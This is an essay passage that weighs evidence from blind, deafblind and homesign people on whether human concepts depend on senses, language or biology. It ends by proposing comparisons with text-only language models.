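The blind and sighted groups gave similar average ratings for vision, but they differed on which things they rated as most visual. The table compares the correlation between the two groups' ratings with the highest correlation that could be expected, given how consistently each group rated. That maximum is about √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two groups' average ratings.

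| Sense | Correlation between the groups | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Touch | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hearing | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Taste | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Sensations inside the body | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Vision | 0.55 | 0.90 |

Blind and sighted people's ratings agreed as closely as they possibly could for touch, and fell furthest short of that for vision. Sighted people rated perfume as more visual than blind people did (3.47 against 2.12), perhaps because they had seen the bottles, while blind people rated kerosene as more visual (2.47 against 0.84). Agreement also fell short for taste, which nobody in either group lacked, so we should be cautious about attributing the shortfall for vision to blindness. Most things that aren't food have hardly any taste, so their order on the taste scale may be close to arbitrary.

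Some of the participants had also once been able to see. Twelve of the 17 were blind from birth, but one lost her sight at age five. Early sight could have made the two groups' visual ratings more alike.

The study supports the third premise, that people can replace a missing experience, but shows that the replacement is imperfect. Touch can't be the only replacement, because the groups' average visual ratings also matched for animals, where touch could have helped little. The researchers therefore point to language as the likely source.

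### Doing without several senses at once

Studies of people who lack one kind of experience can't show what would happen to someone who lacked every kind, and the fourth premise doesn't account for this. For example, a woman can find out whether a cup is cracked by looking at it or by running a finger round the rim. She can manage without one of these senses, but it doesn't follow that she can manage without both. Someone could tell her about the crack, but that person would have had to look or feel.

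Deafblind people come closest to testing it, because they lack two senses. The best known is Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. According to McGill University, she learned that finger movements could name objects, then learned names for actions and eventually whole sentences. Within months she was writing letters. On walks, her companions described the view, and she asked questions until she could picture all of it.

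Keller denied that she was cut off from what other people enjoy. In an essay quoted by Library of America (2024), she argued that touch gave her experiences that others miss because their own sense of touch is "uncultivated". Her descriptions of landscapes are less useful as evidence. She had read many descriptions by sighted people, so the old charge of verbalism would apply to her as much as to any blind pupil.

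Researchers have tested other deafblind people more systematically, including users of the Tadoma method, who place a hand on a speaker's face to feel the movements of speech. In *The implications of the tadoma method of speechreading for spoken language processing*, Reed (1996) reports on experienced users, some of whom had become deafblind at around 18 months. They could understand speech at slow to normal speeds with reasonable accuracy, and their command of English compared well with that of hearing people in many areas.

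That is impressive for people who received all their English through the skin, but Reed's findings concern language, not whether "red" or "thunder" meant the same to them as to others. People who mastered a difficult method are also unlikely to be typical. Rick Joy, a Tadoma user, told Acoustics Today (*Does Sensory Modality Matter?*, 2019) that he knew of only eight people left in the United States who were trained in Tadoma.

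All these people had also seen and heard for at least a year. So had Laura Bridgman, who became deafblind at two and started learning language at seven. Before that, according to The Psychologist, she had a few simple gestures and used an old boot as a doll. She evidently had some idea of a doll without a word for it, though she may have formed that idea while she could still see.

### People born deafblind

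Studying people deafblind from birth would be a stricter test, but their lives differ from other people's in so many ways that the results are hard to interpret. Costain and Rose (2026), in *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities*, report that most never acquire the language of any community. Nearly all have some sight or hearing. Most also have other disabilities, which may affect their movement, their sense of touch or how their brains process what they see and hear.

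The lack of language is also partly a matter of definition. Costain and Rose count people as congenitally deafblind only if their loss of sight and hearing is severe enough to keep language from starting to develop in the usual way. A child with a similar loss who picked up language anyway would not count.

In a review of 13 studies, deafblind children rarely explored objects on their own and had far fewer chances to act on their surroundings. If such a child has unusual concepts, the cause could be the missing senses, but it could equally be the lack of activity, the lack of conversation or brain damage. In the few existing surveys, the severity of sensory loss did not predict how delayed the children's thinking or communication was. This hints that other causes matter a lot, though there are no standard tests for these children. Researchers also don't know how losing both senses changes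 the way the brain processes touch, according to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*.

Teaching seems to make a difference. Meshcheryakov's *Awakening to Life* (1974), on the education of deafblind children in the Soviet Union, reports that children achieved more the earlier their instruction began. By the end of the preparatory stage, a child was expected to follow a timetable, look after himself, find his way around, make plasticine models, and use signs and some finger-spelling. Meshcheryakov believed that such a programme formed the child's mind. His account doesn't separate the effect of an early start from the effects of better health or more hearing, but it suggests that these children depend heavily on other people to arrange their experience.

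Deafblind people show that someone who loses both sight and hearing in infancy can still learn a language well. They don't show that a learner can do without any senses, because after their illnesses Keller and the Tadoma users learned everything through touch, which a text-only model lacks.

### What biology could explain

The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because every person in these studies has a human brain. For many of the tasks researchers have tried, blind people and people born without hands have much the same brain organisation as others. Their agreement with other people might come partly from evolved traits that all humans share.

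How plausible an innate explanation is depends on the concept. A blind person who knows that school buses are yellow must have learned it, because nobody could inherit that fact. But blind and sighted people agree that two gems of the same kind should match in colour and that two cars of the same kind needn't. Perhaps all humans are disposed to think that natural things of one kind share an inner nature, and need very little experience to start applying the idea. A learner without that disposition might know just as many facts about colours but generalise from them differently.

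Human needs could have a similar effect. Ostarek and Bottini point out that the colour of fruit often matters, because a green banana isn't ripe and a black one may be rotten, while the colour of a wild animal rarely matters. Blind people know the colours of fruit and vegetables better than those of animals. They eat these foods too, so they have a reason to remember what people say about the colours.

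Human biology isn't always enough for someone to develop a concept, though. Some deaf people grow up in hearing families without access to a sign language and communicate with gestures they invent, called homesigns. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* examines whether such adults understand that another person can believe something untrue. They had human brains and normal sight, and had watched other people interact all their lives.

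In one task, the correct answer was a plate with four cookies, because someone who went by appearances would think it was best. The homesigners consistently chose a plate with two, which fitted what they had learned earlier in the experiment. They remembered what they had learned but didn't take account of what the other person didn't know. Hearing experimenters ran the tests, which may have affected the results. Still, it seems that sight and a human brain don't guarantee an adult's understanding of other minds, and that language contributes a good deal.

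This gives some support to convergence, because if language contributes so much to people's concepts, a learner with a great deal of language might need less from biology. But the homesigners show only that a human brain is not sufficient, and language might not have the same effect on a learner without a human brain.

### A language made by people who see

Agreement between blind and sighted people about colour is weak evidence that anyone would arrive at the same distinctions independently, because sighted people put those distinctions into the language that blind people learn. Similarly, when two students get the same answer to a difficult calculation, their agreement is good evidence that anyone competent would get it too only if neither copied from the other.

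The colour ring, for example, comes from how human eyes and brains process light. Wavelengths form a line, with red at one end and violet at the other, but people find violet similar to red, and those who see this way have passed the similarity on in their talk. A creature with different eyes could study the same rainbow without finding the ring. If it learned English, it might well learn that violet is like red, as some people born blind do, but it would be learning from humans about human vision.

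Even sighted people may depend on language for part of what they know about colour. Ostarek and Bottini describe a patient with brain damage who could see colours normally and state the usual colours of objects, but had great difficulty naming colours and matching a patch of colour to a grey picture of an object that usually has that colour. Researchers concluded that sight alone may tie colours closely to particular objects, and that people need language to think of a colour apart from those objects. One patient can't establish this, but if it is right, blind and sighted people learn colour concepts in more similar ways than it seems, because the same words help both to separate colours from things.

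People born without hands also speak a language shaped by people with hands, with many verbs such as "grab" and "knit". This matters less for them than for people born blind, because they can see the actions these verbs describe.

People who can't see can create a language. *From Contact to Conversation* (Gagne and Broadway, 2025) traces protactile, a language of touch, to DeafBlind people in Seattle who in 2007 stopped relying on interpreters and began talking to one another directly. In American Sign Language, the signs for "mother" and "father" differ in whether the hand is at the chin or the forehead, a difference that is hard to feel. Protactile users replaced these signs with finger movements on the listener's body. To describe someone walking, a speaker's fingers walk along the listener's arm or leg.

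The founders of protactile, however, often already knew American Sign Language and, to varying degrees, English. They already had concepts such as "mother" and were looking for a better way to express them, so protactile is not an independent invention of concepts. Gagne and Broadway have started to study what happens when a DeafBlind toddler learns from a DeafBlind adult who uses protactile. In 13 minutes of video from the fourth month, they counted over 300 touches, and the child had begun to produce one of the language's attention-getting taps. This evidence is early and comes from one child, who was learning how to hold a conversation and not yet how to sort things into categories.

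### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Two explanations of the agreement remain. The information that reaches people may be enough for any capable learner to form human concepts, or the learner may also need human biology. Another study of blind and sighted adults is unlikely to show which explanation is right, because both groups have the information and the biology.

Language models could, in principle, show whether these inferences require a human brain, because they learn from language without having one. A fair test would require training a model on roughly as much language as a child hears, then asking it and people born blind the same questions about invented objects. If the model made the same inferences, a human brain would not be necessary for them. If it failed, the reason could be that it lacks human biology, but it could also be that its learning method was poor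 or that it had no one to ask.

Researchers can also vary a model's senses while keeping the rest of it fixed, which they can't do with people. Yang and colleagues came close when they compared language models with versions given visual training, which showed no clear advantage. But their models had learned language first. A closer parallel would be to train one model on sights and words together from the start, and another on words alone.

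Comparing speakers of different languages could show how much of the agreement among people comes from language. Russian has separate words for light and dark blue. If people born blind get their colour concepts from language, blind Russian speakers should treat these two colours as more distinct than blind English speakers do, and each group should resemble sighted speakers of its own language. If something in the human brain were responsible, the two blind groups should resemble each other.

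Homesigners, who can see but have little language, could answer the questions about gems and cars if researchers found a way to ask without words. If they and people born blind, who do have language, both expected gems but not cars to match in colour, neither sight nor language would be necessary on its own. But each could still make up for the lack of the other, as with the cracked cup, or both groups could rely on a disposition they were born with. A text-only model that made the same inferences would show that this disposition isn't needed.
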